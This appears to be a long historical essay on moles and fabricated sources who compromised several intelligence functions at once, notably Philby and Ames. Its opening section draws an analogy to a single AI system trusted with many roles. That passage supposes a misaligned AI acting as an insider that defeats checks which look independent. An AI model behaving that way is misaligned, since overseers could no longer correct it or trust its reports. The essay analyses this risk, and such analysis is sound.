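# Spies and false sources who compromised several intelligence functions at once, and what they suggest about relying on one trusted AI

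## The cases, the work of an intelligence service, and the comparison with AI

An intelligence service is a government organisation that gathers information that foreign states and armed groups try to keep secret, works out what it means, and passes the result to decision-makers. Different officers do different parts of this work, partly so that they may catch each other's mistakes. In a few well-documented cases this check failed because the separate parts all relied on the same person. Usually this was an employee who secretly served a foreign power, but in one case it was a source who had made up his story. The best known are Kim Philby, one of the British spies known as the Cambridge Five; the Americans Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes; and an Iraqi asylum seeker codenamed Curveball.

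Writers on artificial intelligence have recently become interested in this history. A government that gives one AI system many jobs may come to depend on it much as these services depended on a few people. Understanding what that would involve requires knowing how the parts of intelligence work fit together when the work goes well.

### How information becomes a decision

Most of the official evidence is American. In 2005 a presidential commission on the failure of US intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, known as the WMD Commission, attached a guide for outsiders to its findings. *An Intelligence Community Primer* describes intelligence work as a loop. Policymakers state what they need to know, collectors try to obtain it, analysts judge what it means, and a finished report goes back to the policymakers, whose reaction guides the next round.

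Collection is the gathering of information, which can come from intercepted messages, satellite pictures, technical sensors, newspapers or people. A person who secretly supplies information to an intelligence service is called an asset, or human source, and the officer who recruits and meets that person is a case officer. The information collected is called "raw" intelligence. It is often incomplete, one report may contradict another, and foreign powers occasionally plant some of it.

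Someone has to check the source, a process called asset validation. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq, the collecting agency should confirm that the source has the access he claims, test his reliability and motives, and make sure that no hostile service controls him. Analysts can help, but they work mainly from what the source has reported. They can tell whether his story is consistent, whether it is technically possible, and whether a man in the job he claims could know such things. A careful liar might satisfy them on all three points, so the rest of the checking falls to officers who can reach the source directly, or at least find out more about him.

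Counterintelligence is the work of finding and defeating foreign spying, including by spies inside one's own service. In the United States, the FBI has the main responsibility for it at home and the CIA has it abroad. It overlaps with asset validation, since a source who has fallen under enemy control is also a counterintelligence problem. Officers cannot judge whether the service's sources are genuine without knowing who they are, so counterintelligence officers need some of the widest access in the service. Ames held such a post. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), his branch reviewed whether Soviet assets were genuine and whether Moscow had discovered them, and the job put him in a position to see every CIA operation worldwide that involved Soviet intelligence officers.

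In the next stage, analysis, "all-source" analysts combine reports from spies, intercepts, photographs and public material to write finished intelligence. The most formal product of analysis is an estimate, a written judgement for policymakers. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council produces National Intelligence Estimates on behalf of all the intelligence agencies.

Estimates, daily reports and spoken briefings are the main forms of policy advice. Analysts are supposed to describe the world and leave the choice of policy to others, but their descriptions strongly influence which policies look sensible. A president or minister rarely has the time or access to read the raw reports.

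Allied services also exchange what they know, which intelligence officers call liaison. One service may receive another's reports without meeting the source, because the ally wants to protect him or simply refuses to allow a meeting. The receiving service then accepts much of the ally's judgement of him along with his information.

### One report, followed from start to finish

An invented example shows how much each step depends on the one before. A welder at a foreign naval yard tells a case officer that the yard will finish two submarines next year instead of one. The case officer writes this up. Colleagues confirm that the welder works at the yard and that his information about another ship last year was right. Counterintelligence officers search their files for any sign that his own government has found him out, and find none. An analyst compares the report with satellite photographs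 of extra steel arriving at the yard, and writes that the fleet is growing faster than expected. The defence minister reads the analyst's summary and orders more patrol aircraft. The service also sends a copy of the report to an allied service.

Nobody in this sequence repeats the work of the person before them. The analyst never meets the welder, but reads a line at the head of the report that describes him as reliable. The minister does not see even that line. No service could run any other way, but it means that people later in the sequence adopt the confidence of those earlier in it without seeing the grounds for it.

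In a second version of this example, everything is the same except that the yard's security police caught the welder six months ago and have dictated his reports ever since. He does work at the yard, and his report last year was true, so he still passes validation. The extra steel is for a ferry, but it is consistent with what he reports. The ally repeats his report in its own assessment and sends that back, and to a busy reader it looks like a second source. If the police learned about the welder from a traitor in the counterintelligence branch, then the files that officers searched for signs of trouble were in the traitor's care.

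Every check has produced a reassuring answer, but the answers are worth very little because each depended on the welder or the traitor. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing. This differs from bad luck, in which safeguards happen to fail one after another for unrelated reasons.

### The people

Philby was a senior officer of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and spied for the Soviet Union for decades. He rose to head the MI6 section that worked against Soviet intelligence, and later went to Washington as MI6's chief liaison with the Americans. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, stresses that Philby could see which sources mattered and what doubts the British were beginning to have. He was one of the Cambridge Five, along with Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt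 and John Cairncross. All five had studied at Cambridge University, and Soviet intelligence recruited them in the 1930s.

Ames worked for the CIA for 31 years. In April 1985 he began selling secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, which paid him roughly $2.5 million. At his sentencing he admitted betraying "virtually all Soviet agents" known to him, including those working for allied services.

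Hanssen spent most of his 25-year FBI career on Soviet counterintelligence, so his job was to help defeat the service he was secretly working for. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) reports that he betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. He also handed over American plans for nuclear war. His spying overlapped with Ames's for several years, and both men died in prison, according to the Associated Press' *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets, dies* (2026).

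Montes was an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies military intelligence to the Pentagon and the armed forces. Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, while she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. She joined the DIA the following year, according to the chronology in the DoD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), and stayed for sixteen years. The Washington Times (2003) counted her case among the most damaging, citing her ability to influence US policy as one reason. But her actual effect on policy decisions is harder to establish than the loss of Ames's agents.

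*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), following CBS News, identifies Curveball as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. He arrived in Munich in November 1999, asked for asylum, and told the German foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Germans shared his claims with the DIA, which circulated almost 100 reports from him among American agencies. An October 2002 estimate, issued five months before the invasion of Iraq, relied mainly on him for its claim about the mobile plants, which did not exist.

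| Person | Position held | Years | Functions affected | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Philby | Senior MI6 officer; head of its anti-Soviet section; chief liaison in Washington | Soviet agent from 1934; fled in 1963 | Counterintelligence, collection, exchange with allies | Escaped to Moscow |
| Aldrich Ames | CIA officer; chief of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations | 1985–1994 | Collection, asset validation, counterintelligence; later, through false reports, analysis and policy advice | Arrest in February 1994; life sentence; died in prison in January 2026 |
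| Robert Hanssen | FBI agent, mostly in Soviet counterintelligence | 1979–81, 1985–91, 1999–2001 | Counterintelligence, collection; also military secrets | Arrest in February 2001; life sentence; died in prison in 2023 |
| Ana Montes | Senior DIA analyst on Cuba | 1984–2001 | Analysis, policy advice, collection | Arrest in September 2001; 25-year sentence |
| Curveball | None; an asylum seeker who talked to German intelligence | Reports reached US agencies in 2000–2001 | Asset validation, analysis, policy advice, exchange with allies | The CIA declared his reporting fabricated and recalled it in May 2004 |

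The fourth column marks where the trouble reached. It is not a measure of how much harm followed in each place.

### Moles, controlled sources and fabricators

Accounts of intelligence failure often run together three situations that differ in who is lying and on whose behalf.

Philby, Ames, Hanssen and Montes were moles, employees of one intelligence service who secretly worked for another. A mole is one kind of trusted insider, meaning a person or system that has authorised access and that an organisation relies on, whether or not the trust is deserved. Moles are best known for stealing secrets, but they also keep doing their official jobs. If a mole's job is to assess sources, hunt spies or write estimates, the adversary has someone inside the process the service uses to reach its conclusions.

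A controlled source, like the welder after his arrest, is an asset who reports what the opposing service wants reported. He works outside the service he deceives and may never see one of its files. The mix of true and false information he passes on is called feed material. Some of it must be true, because a service would soon stop listening to a source whose every report proved wrong. Moles and controlled sources can occur together, because once a mole has named an asset, the other side can either arrest the asset or leave him in place and decide what he says from then on. Ames's betrayals led to something like this.

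A fabricator invents information for his own reasons, with no opposing service behind him. Curveball was a fabricator, and one CIA officer noticed that he had been more forthcoming when he still needed help with resettlement. Even a thorough search for hostile control would not have caught him, because no hostile service controlled him. The more ordinary validation checks, on his access and motive, might have exposed him.

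Curveball was never an insider. He worked for no American agency, held no security clearance and saw no American secrets. Before the war, the German service refused to let US officers question him, and only one American official met him, once, in May 2000. His case belongs with the others only because collectors, analysts and policymakers all came to rely on one man's word. It can show nothing about traitors, so arguments that treat him as a kind of Philby are mistaken from the start.

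The three are easy to confuse because an analyst reading a false report may not be able to tell from it whether an enemy wrote it, a refugee made it up, or a colleague vouched for it despite knowing better.

### The comparison with AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Giving a wrong answer because it lacks the facts does not by itself make a system misaligned. An unintended aim may arise from training without an enemy or anyone else having put it there on purpose.

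*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) applies the official American concept of an insider to such systems. The concept is based on authorised access and on harm, caused knowingly or not, and could include a machine. The CIA already plans to give AI such access. Graves cites the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, who said in April 2026 that within a couple of years the agency would build AI "co-workers" into its analysts' software to help draft key judgements and compare drafts with professional standards.

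Suppose an intelligence service uses one AI system to sort incoming reports, check sources against the files, look for signs of a spy, draft estimates, prepare the minister's briefing and summarise what allies send. Ames helped decide which sources were genuine, Montes wrote analysis, and Philby handled the exchange with an ally. The AI system could fill roles like all three of theirs at once. If it were misaligned, officers at each stage might be reassured by the checks at other stages, even though the same system had done those checks too.

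Later sections cover whether an AI system resembles these people closely enough for their history to be a guide. The answer depends on what the people did and why their colleagues failed to notice, so the cases come first, beginning with Philby's.

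## How one position reached many functions: Kim Philby and the Cambridge Five

Between the mid-1930s and 1951, Soviet intelligence had agents at one time or another in the Foreign Office, the Treasury, MI6, the domestic security service MI5, and Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. MI5 and MI6 each had a branch for catching spies, and during the war each branch had a Soviet mole.

Much of the five's coverage came from ordinary careers rather than a plan. Able graduates moved between departments, especially in wartime, and these five took their Soviet contacts with them. Dunton, in *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*, an account of the MI5 files that the UK National Archives released in January 2025, considers the usual term "spy ring" misleading because the men took separate paths and worked largely on their own. Cairncross apparently never realised that there were others, although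 he knew all four. According to *Triplex*, a collection of British secrets recovered from Soviet archives (West and Tsarev, 2009), Blunt had taught him French, Burgess had approached him to spy, Maclean had shared a room with him at the Foreign Office and Philby had worked beside him in MI6.

### Five careers

| Person | Where he worked | Some of what he could see |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Philby | Special Operations Executive (wartime sabotage); MI6 | Staff lists, plans for operations against the Soviet Union, reports from defectors |
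| Donald Maclean | Foreign Office, in London, Paris, Washington and Cairo | Embassy telegrams; later the papers of the American Department, which he headed |
| Guy Burgess | MI6, MI5, Foreign Office | Cabinet and Chiefs of Staff minutes, negotiating positions |
| Anthony Blunt | MI5, 1940–45 | Counter-espionage files, names of informants in foreign embassies |
| John Cairncross | Foreign Office, Cabinet Office, Bletchley Park, MI6, Treasury | Decrypted German messages |

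Blunt's job shows how much access a fairly junior post could give. He was personal assistant to Guy Liddell, the head of MI5's counter-espionage division, and helped to supervise the secret copying of papers from neutral countries' diplomatic bags. A colleague once drew up a list of MI5's informants inside foreign embassies in London. The colleague disliked having such a list on paper and begged Blunt to destroy it after reading it, but Blunt sent it to Moscow.

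*Stalin's Englishman*, a doctoral thesis in which Lownie builds on his biography of Burgess, reports that Burgess passed 4,604 documents between 1941 and 1945. Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross* gives 5,832 for Cairncross over the same years. Both figures come from KGB archives, and the Russian authorities chose what to release from them. The figures also count a short telegram the same as a long Cabinet paper. Lownie warns that even a complete list of the documents would not tell historians who in Moscow saw them, when, or what they did next. Soviet staff never translated some of Burgess's material, and according to West and Tsarev, they typed on the blank backs of many original documents when paper ran short during the war.

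The five also chose for themselves what to take, so Moscow saw what they thought it should see. According to West and Tsarev, the five differed from other Soviet agents in that they neither asked for guidance nor accepted it.

### Section IX and the Volkov affair

Philby was already a Soviet agent when he reported the Spanish Civil War for *The Times*. He joined the Special Operations Executive in 1940 and moved to MI6 in September 1941, where he ran the counter-espionage branch's work on Spain and Portugal. In 1944 he took charge of Section IX, the anti-Soviet section.

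Philby's access differed from Blunt's or Cairncross's because, as head of Section IX, he had a say in what Britain did about Soviet spies. Someone at Bletchley Park could steal decrypts but had no such influence. West and Tsarev print papers from Philby that include a list of the section's staff and MI6's plans for operations against the Soviet Union and for its own reorganisation after the war. Moscow could therefore study the British effort against it before that effort had properly begun. Reports of Soviet espionage in Britain would also naturally go to him.

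Such a report came from Istanbul in September 1945. Hale's *Espionage, Double-Dealing and Mystery* reconstructs the episode from memoirs and earlier histories. Konstantin Volkov was officially the Soviet vice-consul there, but he said he was the deputy head of Soviet intelligence in Turkey. On 27 August he wrote to his British counterpart, N. H. Page, asking for a meeting. Page lost the letter and forgot about it. On 4 September Volkov came to Page's office with his wife Zoya and said he wanted to defect.

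Nine days later he returned with written terms. He wanted £50,000 and asylum for the two of them under new identities. In return he offered, among other things, the names of 314 Soviet agents in Turkey and 250 in Britain. (The Independent's report on the MI5 files puts the number inside the British establishment at nine.) Two of the agents in Britain worked in the Foreign Office, and another was "head of a section of the British counter-espionage in London". Hale thinks this was almost certainly Philby.

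Volkov warned the British that Moscow had broken their diplomatic code and insisted that they write about him only by diplomatic bag, which went by courier and added several days' delay. Hale dates the arrival of the consulate's report in London to 9 September, but Volkov delivered his written terms around the 13th, so the true date must be later. The report warned that a section head in British counter-espionage was a Soviet agent. Sir Stewart Menzies, the chief of MI6, passed it by the normal route to Philby, who was that section head.

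Nobody needed to suspect Philby personally to see the difficulty, because Volkov had described a post and few people in London held one like it. Menzies could have kept the report from all of them until he knew more. Hale goes further, saying that Philby was "fairly clearly" one of the agents in question. Hindsight probably influenced that judgment, but Hale is right that the people responsible never explained their choice.

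Philby wrote in his memoirs that he stared at the papers for longer than he needed to, to collect his thoughts. According to later Soviet accounts, he then had an urgent meeting with his controller, Boris Krotov. He also persuaded Menzies to send him to Istanbul to interview Volkov, and did not arrive until between 26 and 28 September. In early October he and Page twice telephoned the Soviet consulate and asked for Volkov, but could not reach him. Soviet officers had sedated Volkov and his wife, carried them on stretchers to an aircraft and flown them to Moscow, where interrogators tortured and executed them. Historians disagree about whether the flight left two days before Philby landed or a few hours before his second call.

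Philby then had to explain what had gone wrong. He maintained that Volkov must have changed his mind. Another innocent explanation was available, because someone at the consulate had mentioned Volkov's name on the telephone to Ankara, and the British assumed the Soviets had been listening. Philby knew that some people suspected a tip-off, but he later wrote that this theory had no solid evidence behind it and "was not worth including in my report". Menzies accepted that Volkov had lost his nerve.

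Philby's post had therefore let him read the accusation against himself and others, warn the others, take over the case, slow it down and write the official account of its failure. He didn't have to break into anything, because handling the case was his job as head of Section IX. Nothing in Hale's account suggests that anyone else at MI6 headquarters examined the case independently.

Loyal people also helped Philby unintentionally. Page's forgetfulness caused a week's delay. The British ambassador, Sir Maurice Peterson, disliked having spies in his embassy and insisted that their business go through London, so nobody told Cyril Machray, MI6's own head of station in Istanbul, until Philby arrived. Hale believes that Machray, if told, would almost certainly have moved the Volkovs quickly to a safe house and then to Britain. John Reed, then a diplomat at the embassy, instead blamed MI6 for taking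 so long to send anyone, according to Spartacus Educational's *Konstantin Volkov*. The two complaints are compatible. The ambassador's rule removed the one route that did not pass through Philby. If Machray had known in the first week of September, Volkov might have been safe before Philby read his letter.

For many years the evidence that Philby had betrayed Volkov was strong but circumstantial. The files released in 2025 contain his admission. Dunton reports that when an MI6 colleague confronted him in Beirut in January 1963, Philby conceded that he had passed information about Volkov to the Russians.

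### Istanbul and Washington

In February 1947 MI6 sent Philby back to Istanbul, this time as its head of station. He now ran operations as well as judging threats. One operation sent Georgian exiles across the Turkish frontier to find out whether a resistance network was possible inside Soviet Georgia. The first two were young men born in Paris who, as Philby put it, knew the country "only by hearsay". They crossed in 1948 or early 1949 with weapons and gold coins. Turkish intelligence reported a burst of fire minutes later. One man fell and the other walked away through a wood, and nobody heard from him again. Hale finds no clear evidence that Philby gave them away, but thinks it extremely likely. The crossing was also close to a Soviet garrison town, so it might have failed even if Philby hadn't betrayed them.

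Another task took Philby into military policy. He surveyed eastern Turkey to judge whether it could be held against a Soviet invasion. He rated the chances very low and thought the best hope was to harass the invaders from guerrilla bases. From this he understood that Britain and America would abandon Turkey if war broke out, and that they had to hide this from the Turks, who might otherwise come to terms with Moscow. This would have been valuable to Moscow, but it is uncertain whether he passed it on, because the record of his dealings with his Soviet controller in Ankara is thin.

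In the summer of 1948, three years after the Volkov case, MI6 again relied on Philby to find out what a Soviet defector knew. He interviewed Ismail Akhmedov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had defected to the Turkish police in 1942. The long interviews had no apparent result.

His last posting, from autumn 1949, was the liaison job in Washington, where he began receiving American secrets as well as British ones. The CIA officers he dealt with included James Angleton, who later spent years hunting for moles in his own agency.

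The most dangerous of these secrets for Philby was Venona, the project in which American and British codebreakers were deciphering wartime Soviet messages. It had shown that a Soviet spy had worked in the British embassy in Washington towards the end of the war, but had not yet identified him as Maclean. Ericson (2026), a CIA officer writing under a pen name, notes in the review *The Cambridge Spy Ring* that Philby told Moscow to change its codes and kept it informed of how the search was going.

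### The warning to Maclean

*How a poorly drafted telegram spelled the decline and fall* (Burnett, 2021) uses declassified files to show how close Philby was to the inquiry. He was one of a small group in London and Washington who knew it existed. Less than a month after arriving, he was questioning whether the investigators should concentrate so heavily on junior staff and known communists. This was good advice, but it also brought the search nearer to Maclean, who was neither junior nor a known communist. Philby presumably thought that looking useful was worth the risk, or that the investigators would find Maclean anyway.

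MI5 put Maclean under surveillance in London from 23 April 1951. Burgess, who was working at the British embassy in Washington and living in Philby's basement, returned to London to warn Maclean. On 16 May Philby saw a badly worded telegram and concluded that MI5 would question Maclean soon after 23 May. Soviet intelligence in London decided that the likely date was Monday 28 May and planned to get him out of the country before then.

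MI5 had no such intention. On 24 May officials agreed to interview Maclean between 18 and 25 June, while his wife was in hospital. The foreign secretary approved the plan the next day, and MI5, which had promised to keep the Americans informed, wrote to its Washington representative with a provisional date of 19 June. The news reached Philby too late. Maclean and Burgess left England just before midnight on Friday 25 May, and MI5's watchers did not work weekends.

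Philby's access let him save Maclean, but he mistook part of the plan for all of it, and the mistake did the Soviet side great harm. Maclean was by then drinking heavily and barely able to function, and according to Ericson the KGB decided that Burgess should go with him. Until then MI5 had suspected only Maclean. Burgess had been living in Philby's house, so his disappearance immediately drew suspicion to Philby. Within a year none of the five was of any use to Moscow.

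### Suspicion, clearance and flight

London recalled Philby in June 1951. Dick White, the head of counter-intelligence at MI5, interviewed him three times that month, and the transcripts are among the files released in 2025. Dunton reports that in them Philby tries to blame Burgess for the warning. Coldspur's *Special Bulletin*, by an independent researcher with a low opinion of MI5's competence, harshly criticises White for not mastering the papers his staff had prepared, talking too much and repeatedly suggesting answers. After the second interview, White told Washington that Philby had answered every question frankly.

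A proper interrogation followed on 12 December, when Helenus Milmo, a barrister who had served in MI5, questioned Philby. The transcript runs to 89 pages. Philby often had no answer, but he did not confess. MI6 had already got rid of him (he resigned in July according to Hale, but was dismissed in November according to West and Tsarev). In 1955 Harold Macmillan, then foreign secretary, cleared him in a statement to the House of Commons. Strong suspicion had been enough to end his career in MI6, but without a confession the government had no case it could state in public.

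Proof emerged in 1962. The following January, MI6 sent Nicholas Elliott, an old friend and colleague of Philby's, to confront him in Beirut, where Philby was living. Philby made a carefully limited confession. His typed statement stops at 1940, and in conversation he claimed to have spied from 1934 until 1946, without giving a convincing reason for stopping then. The end date is convenient because it allows for Volkov but excludes the Georgian exiles, everything he learned in Washington and the warning to Maclean. He fled to Moscow before the end of the month.

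Blunt and Cairncross confessed to MI5 in 1964. Blunt did so only after a promise of immunity, and Arthur Martin, the officer who took his confession, thought Blunt was still holding something back. None of the five went to prison for spying.

### The Albanian operations

The most common charge against Philby, after Volkov, is that he wrecked the British and American attempt to undermine Albania's communist government. From 1949 the CIA and MI6 sent exiles into Albania by sea, land and parachute. The Albanian authorities killed or captured many of them. A combined committee in Washington directed the operation, and Nicholas Bethell, whose book *Betrayed* did most to establish the charge, described Philby as its joint commander for nearly two years. In Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, Philby knew most of the plans from the earliest stages and is the villain of the story. Philby later accepted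 that role and said he had no regrets.

Philby was almost certainly in a position to betray the Albanian operation, and he probably did, but Bethell's own research gives some reason to doubt that it would have succeeded otherwise. *Secrets of the murderous Albanian betrayal now revealed*, a 1984 newspaper article on that research, reports that the Americans dropped three more groups on 23 July 1951, about two months after Philby's recall. Albanian forces burned one group alive in a house and killed another as it landed. They killed two members of the third and captured the other two. The work was no safer after Philby's removal, but these deaths do not clear him, because whatever he had told Moscow about the exiles and the methods remained useful after he left Washington.

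A later disaster is harder to connect with Philby. In 1952 the Albanians captured a radio operator called Prenzi and made him a controlled source by forcing him to keep transmitting. Acast's *Stephen Long Drops Into 1949 Albania*, an outline of the historian's work, says Prenzi did all he could to give himself away. He had broken his right arm trying to escape, and he sent his messages with his left hand so that his touch on the key would seem wrong. The CIA did not want to believe it had lost him, and sent in nine more men.

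Long, who has spent years in the CIA's files on the operation, offers several explanations that do not depend on Philby. Italian naval intelligence had mapped the exile networks before the first man crossed the border. This suggests that the secret was poorly kept, though it does not prove that the Albanian government had mapped the networks too. Inside Albania, the security service had informants down to village level and could call on militia, border guards and special pursuit units. The infiltrators had little training and often landed miles from where they were meant to. According to a declassified CIA record of the early planning, the British had not been greatly concerned about security, while the Americans pressed for every precaution.

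Other accounts stress confusion on the Western side. According to OverDrive's description, Albert Lulushi's history of the operation blames inexperienced CIA officers, rivalry within and between the Western services, and quarrels among the exiles. Long and Cormac (2024) found in *Friends Disunited* that the two allies had different objectives, and that each came to care more about influencing the other than about weakening the Albanian regime.

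Long (2024), in *Anglo-American Covert Action in Albania*, concludes that writers have widely overstated Philby's role. He also argues that the operation was meant to harass the government, not overthrow it, and that fewer men died than most accounts claim. Audioboom's *A Rich Harvest of Bitter Fruit*, which publicizes his 2026 book, makes stronger claims, stating that the agencies lost nearly every man they sent and that Philby helped the Albanian security service from the inside. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Philby could have helped the Albanians without deciding the outcome. The Albanians had enough other advantages that the operation would probably have failed anyway. Some of the men who died might have lived longer without his help, but nobody has shown which ones.

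### What Moscow made of it

Ericson writes that from the 1930s until 1951, the KGB soon knew whatever London was considering in diplomacy or intelligence. This only mildly exaggerates what the five could deliver, but it is a much less accurate description of what Moscow believed.

Soviet intelligence found the five too good to be true and assigned a young analyst, Elena Modrzhinskaya, to investigate. By November 1942 she had concluded that they were British plants. Her reasoning, which Lownie sets out, was plausible. All five had communist pasts, and she could not see how a competent service would have let such men in. She also knew from Blunt's reports that Britain was using captured German agents to feed false information to Berlin, so it might well be doing something similar to Moscow.

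Her superiors also argued that the five had not exposed a single valuable British agent in the Soviet Union or in the Soviet embassy in London, although sincere agents in their positions could easily have done so. There were none to expose, because the Foreign Office had forbidden covert work against an ally and British intelligence was concentrating on Germany. But an honest report that no such agents existed would have matched exactly what Moscow expected a liar to say.

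Evidence of this kind could not easily prove Modrzhinskaya wrong. In April 1943 she wrote a long survey of British intelligence work against the Soviet Union, which West and Tsarev reprint. It lists the names, salaries and code numbers of MI6 staff and summarises their messages home. Many of the sources it identifies are Poles and Czechs, whose own services were passing information to the British. She assumed this was only a fraction of what Britain was getting from its agents on Soviet soil. According to West and Tsarev, surveys of this sort relied heavily on material from the Cambridge spies, so Moscow was using their reports while doubting the men themselves.

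Soviet intelligence also told its London station to build a separate network that did not depend on the five, and sent an eight-man surveillance team to catch them meeting their supposed British controllers. None of the eight spoke English, and all wore conspicuously Russian clothes. They found no secret meetings, but reported innocent visitors to the Soviet embassy as suspected MI5 provocateurs.

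Accounts differ on how long the distrust lasted. Spartacus Educational says Moscow doubted most of Cairncross's material until 1943, while The New York Review of Books dates to 1944 Moscow's belief that the five were working on British instructions. Soviet intelligence eventually decided that they were genuine, and it sometimes acted on their information despite its suspicions. In 1943, German air force messages that Cairncross had taken from Bletchley Park helped Soviet aircraft attack German airfields before a major battle, destroying more than 500 planes. Such information is easier to use than a Cabinet paper because a reconnaissance flight can confirm that the aircraft are there.

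The political material is harder to assess. In late 1947, while foreign ministers were meeting in London to discuss Germany, Burgess was working for a Foreign Office minister and handed over more than three hundred documents in about five weeks. Soviet negotiators may have known the British position in advance. Lownie thinks that Burgess did far more harm than earlier writers allowed, but he also reports that Stalin and his circle tended to ignore information that did not fit their assumptions, and that the more explosive a document was, the more they suspected it was a plant. He is also cautious about claims that Burgess and Maclean gave away Western plans in the Korean War. In 1956 an MI5 officer, Graham Mitchell, told his American counterpart that there was no evidence of this. MI5 had good reason to play down the damage to the Americans, but Lownie's reading of the files also suggests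 that the accusation was exaggerated.

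## How Aldrich Ames's betrayals led to false reports reaching presidents

The later stages of the Ames case are much better documented publicly than Moscow's use of Philby's secrets. After the FBI arrested Ames in February 1994, American investigators started from the agents he had betrayed, looked for sources who had come under Soviet control, and traced those sources' reports to the people who read them. Enough of this became public in 1994 and 1995 to show how betrayals by Ames, a counterintelligence officer, led to false reports reaching the White House. The evidence for the early steps is solid, but the effect on American policy is much less certain.

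### The branch chief and the Soviet embassy

Ames returned from Mexico City in September 1983 to run the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations in the CIA's Soviet-East European Division. His recent work had been poor and he drank heavily, but a former colleague from New York, by then a supervisor in the division, asked for him. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, nobody told his new managers about the drinking.

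Besides the Soviet cases that his branch reviewed, Ames could see the agency's plans against the KGB and the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service. In March 1984 he took on a second, part-time job for a CIA field office in Washington, meeting Soviet embassy officials to judge whether the agency could recruit them. The CIA and the FBI both approved, so Ames had official permission to have lunch with Soviet diplomats while he could look up the agency's Soviet sources. The field office, not his own division, was responsible for overseeing the lunches. After his arrest, senior managers in the division said they had not known about them and would have stopped them.

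The CIA nearly moved Ames out of the post before he betrayed anyone. In April 1984 he told the agency he planned to marry Rosario Casas, a Colombian. Because she was a foreign national, the counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive job. The head of the Directorate of Operations, which ran the CIA's spies, agreed, but the committee found no record that anyone acted on the recommendation.

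On 16 April 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy and left an envelope for the senior KGB officer. In it he described two or three Soviets who had offered their services to the CIA, and he asked for $50,000. The CIA believed that the KGB controlled all of these men, so Ames thought he was selling Moscow names it already had. He received the money on 17 May. He later told the KGB that the CIA believed the men were controlled. This was much more useful to the KGB than the names, because a service that runs a controlled source needs to know whether the other side believes him.

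Ames later said that he had meant to stop there. But on 13 June he gave his embassy contact, Sergey Chuvakhin, between five and seven pounds of CIA messages that he had carried out of headquarters in plastic bags. The KGB had not asked for them or made him a new offer. The messages identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union. CIA officials told the committee that they knew of no larger delivery of sensitive material to the KGB at a single meeting. Ames was partly protecting himself, since a source inside the KGB might one day hear about him and tell the Americans.

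Ames went on to give the KGB much more than names. In August and September 1985 he was one of three CIA officers who questioned Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who had just defected. Ames saw him 20 times and told the KGB everything Yurchenko was revealing. From July 1986 Ames spent three years in Rome heading a branch whose work included Soviet operations. There he could see the true names of agents and copies of their reports, and he coordinated the American armed forces' double-agent operations.

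In *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies* (Los Angeles Times, December 1995), Risen quotes then CIA director John Deutch's long list of what Ames had disclosed. The list includes the agency's methods for validating its agents. Moscow therefore knew which sources the CIA trusted and what a new source would have to do to earn the same trust.

### The losses of 1985 and 1986

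The first sign of trouble came in May 1985, before Ames's delivery, when Moscow suddenly recalled a CIA source. On 13 June, the day of the delivery, the KGB broke up a CIA officer's planned meeting with another source in the Soviet Union. Ames's papers named this man too, but investigators think a former CIA trainee, Edward Lee Howard, had already enabled the KGB to identify him. The CIA had prepared Howard for a posting in Moscow and then dismissed him in 1983, and he took revenge by telling the KGB what he had learned. He fled the country in September 1985.

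For a short time, Howard seemed to be the cause of the losses. Then the CIA learned in quick succession that the Soviets had arrested three more sources, one in Moscow and two who had been serving in Europe, one of whom was arrested while home on leave. All three were among the CIA's best human sources anywhere, and the Soviets later executed them. Howard had not known about any of them. The committee counted more than 20 compromised operations from this period and described the result as "a virtual collapse of the CIA's Soviet operations". It judged that Howard could plausibly account for fewer than half of the compromised operations.

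Deutch said that Ames's disclosures in 1985 exposed ten agents, of whom at least nine died, while Time's *The CIA*, a magazine report from November 1995, puts the deaths at ten. The Michigan Daily's *CIA report* (1995), a reprinted Los Angeles Times story, gives a much larger figure of more than 100, which covers all nine years of Ames's spying, other countries as well as the Soviet Union, and people the CIA had only hoped to recruit.

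CIA spy-catchers had assumed that a service with a mole inside the agency would wait before arresting the agents he had betrayed, because a wave of arrests would suggest that he existed. Ames's handlers saw the same risk. They told him they regretted the danger the arrests had put him in, but that their political leaders had given them little choice. The search for him still took years, partly because the KGB worked hard to mislead investigators.

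Meanwhile, the division had lost most of its best sources just as Mikhail Gorbachev was beginning to change the Soviet Union, and Washington wanted more information about the country than ever.

### Sources who survived

The KGB turned captured agents into controlled sources and also sent its own men to offer their services in place of agents who had died. The Michigan Daily's story stresses the turned agents, while Cornwell (1995), in *Bogus reports to White House heap new shame on CIA*, mentions only the replacements. The network was modest in scale, with six or more controlled sources by Time's count, and much of what they supplied was about aircraft, missiles and radar.

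By the spring of 1986 the division was acquiring new Soviet sources, and they seemed to be surviving. Some may have been genuine, but their survival was poor evidence of it, because the KGB would have had no reason to arrest a source it was running itself. Their survival could also have meant that new restrictions were working, since in January the division had sharply reduced the number of people who could see its operations. A few years later, some officers concluded that whatever had caused the losses was no longer doing so.

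Working out which reports to trust was difficult even with Ames in prison and answering questions. The team that assessed the damage divided the CIA's Soviet sources into three groups. The first contained sources whom Ames admitted betraying but who had continued to report. The team treated everything from them as suspect, though it accepted that some of it was probably true. The second contained sources he might have exposed, and investigators argued about them at length. The third contained sources whom neither Ames nor Moscow appeared to have discovered. The team considered their reports credible but had some doubts even about those.

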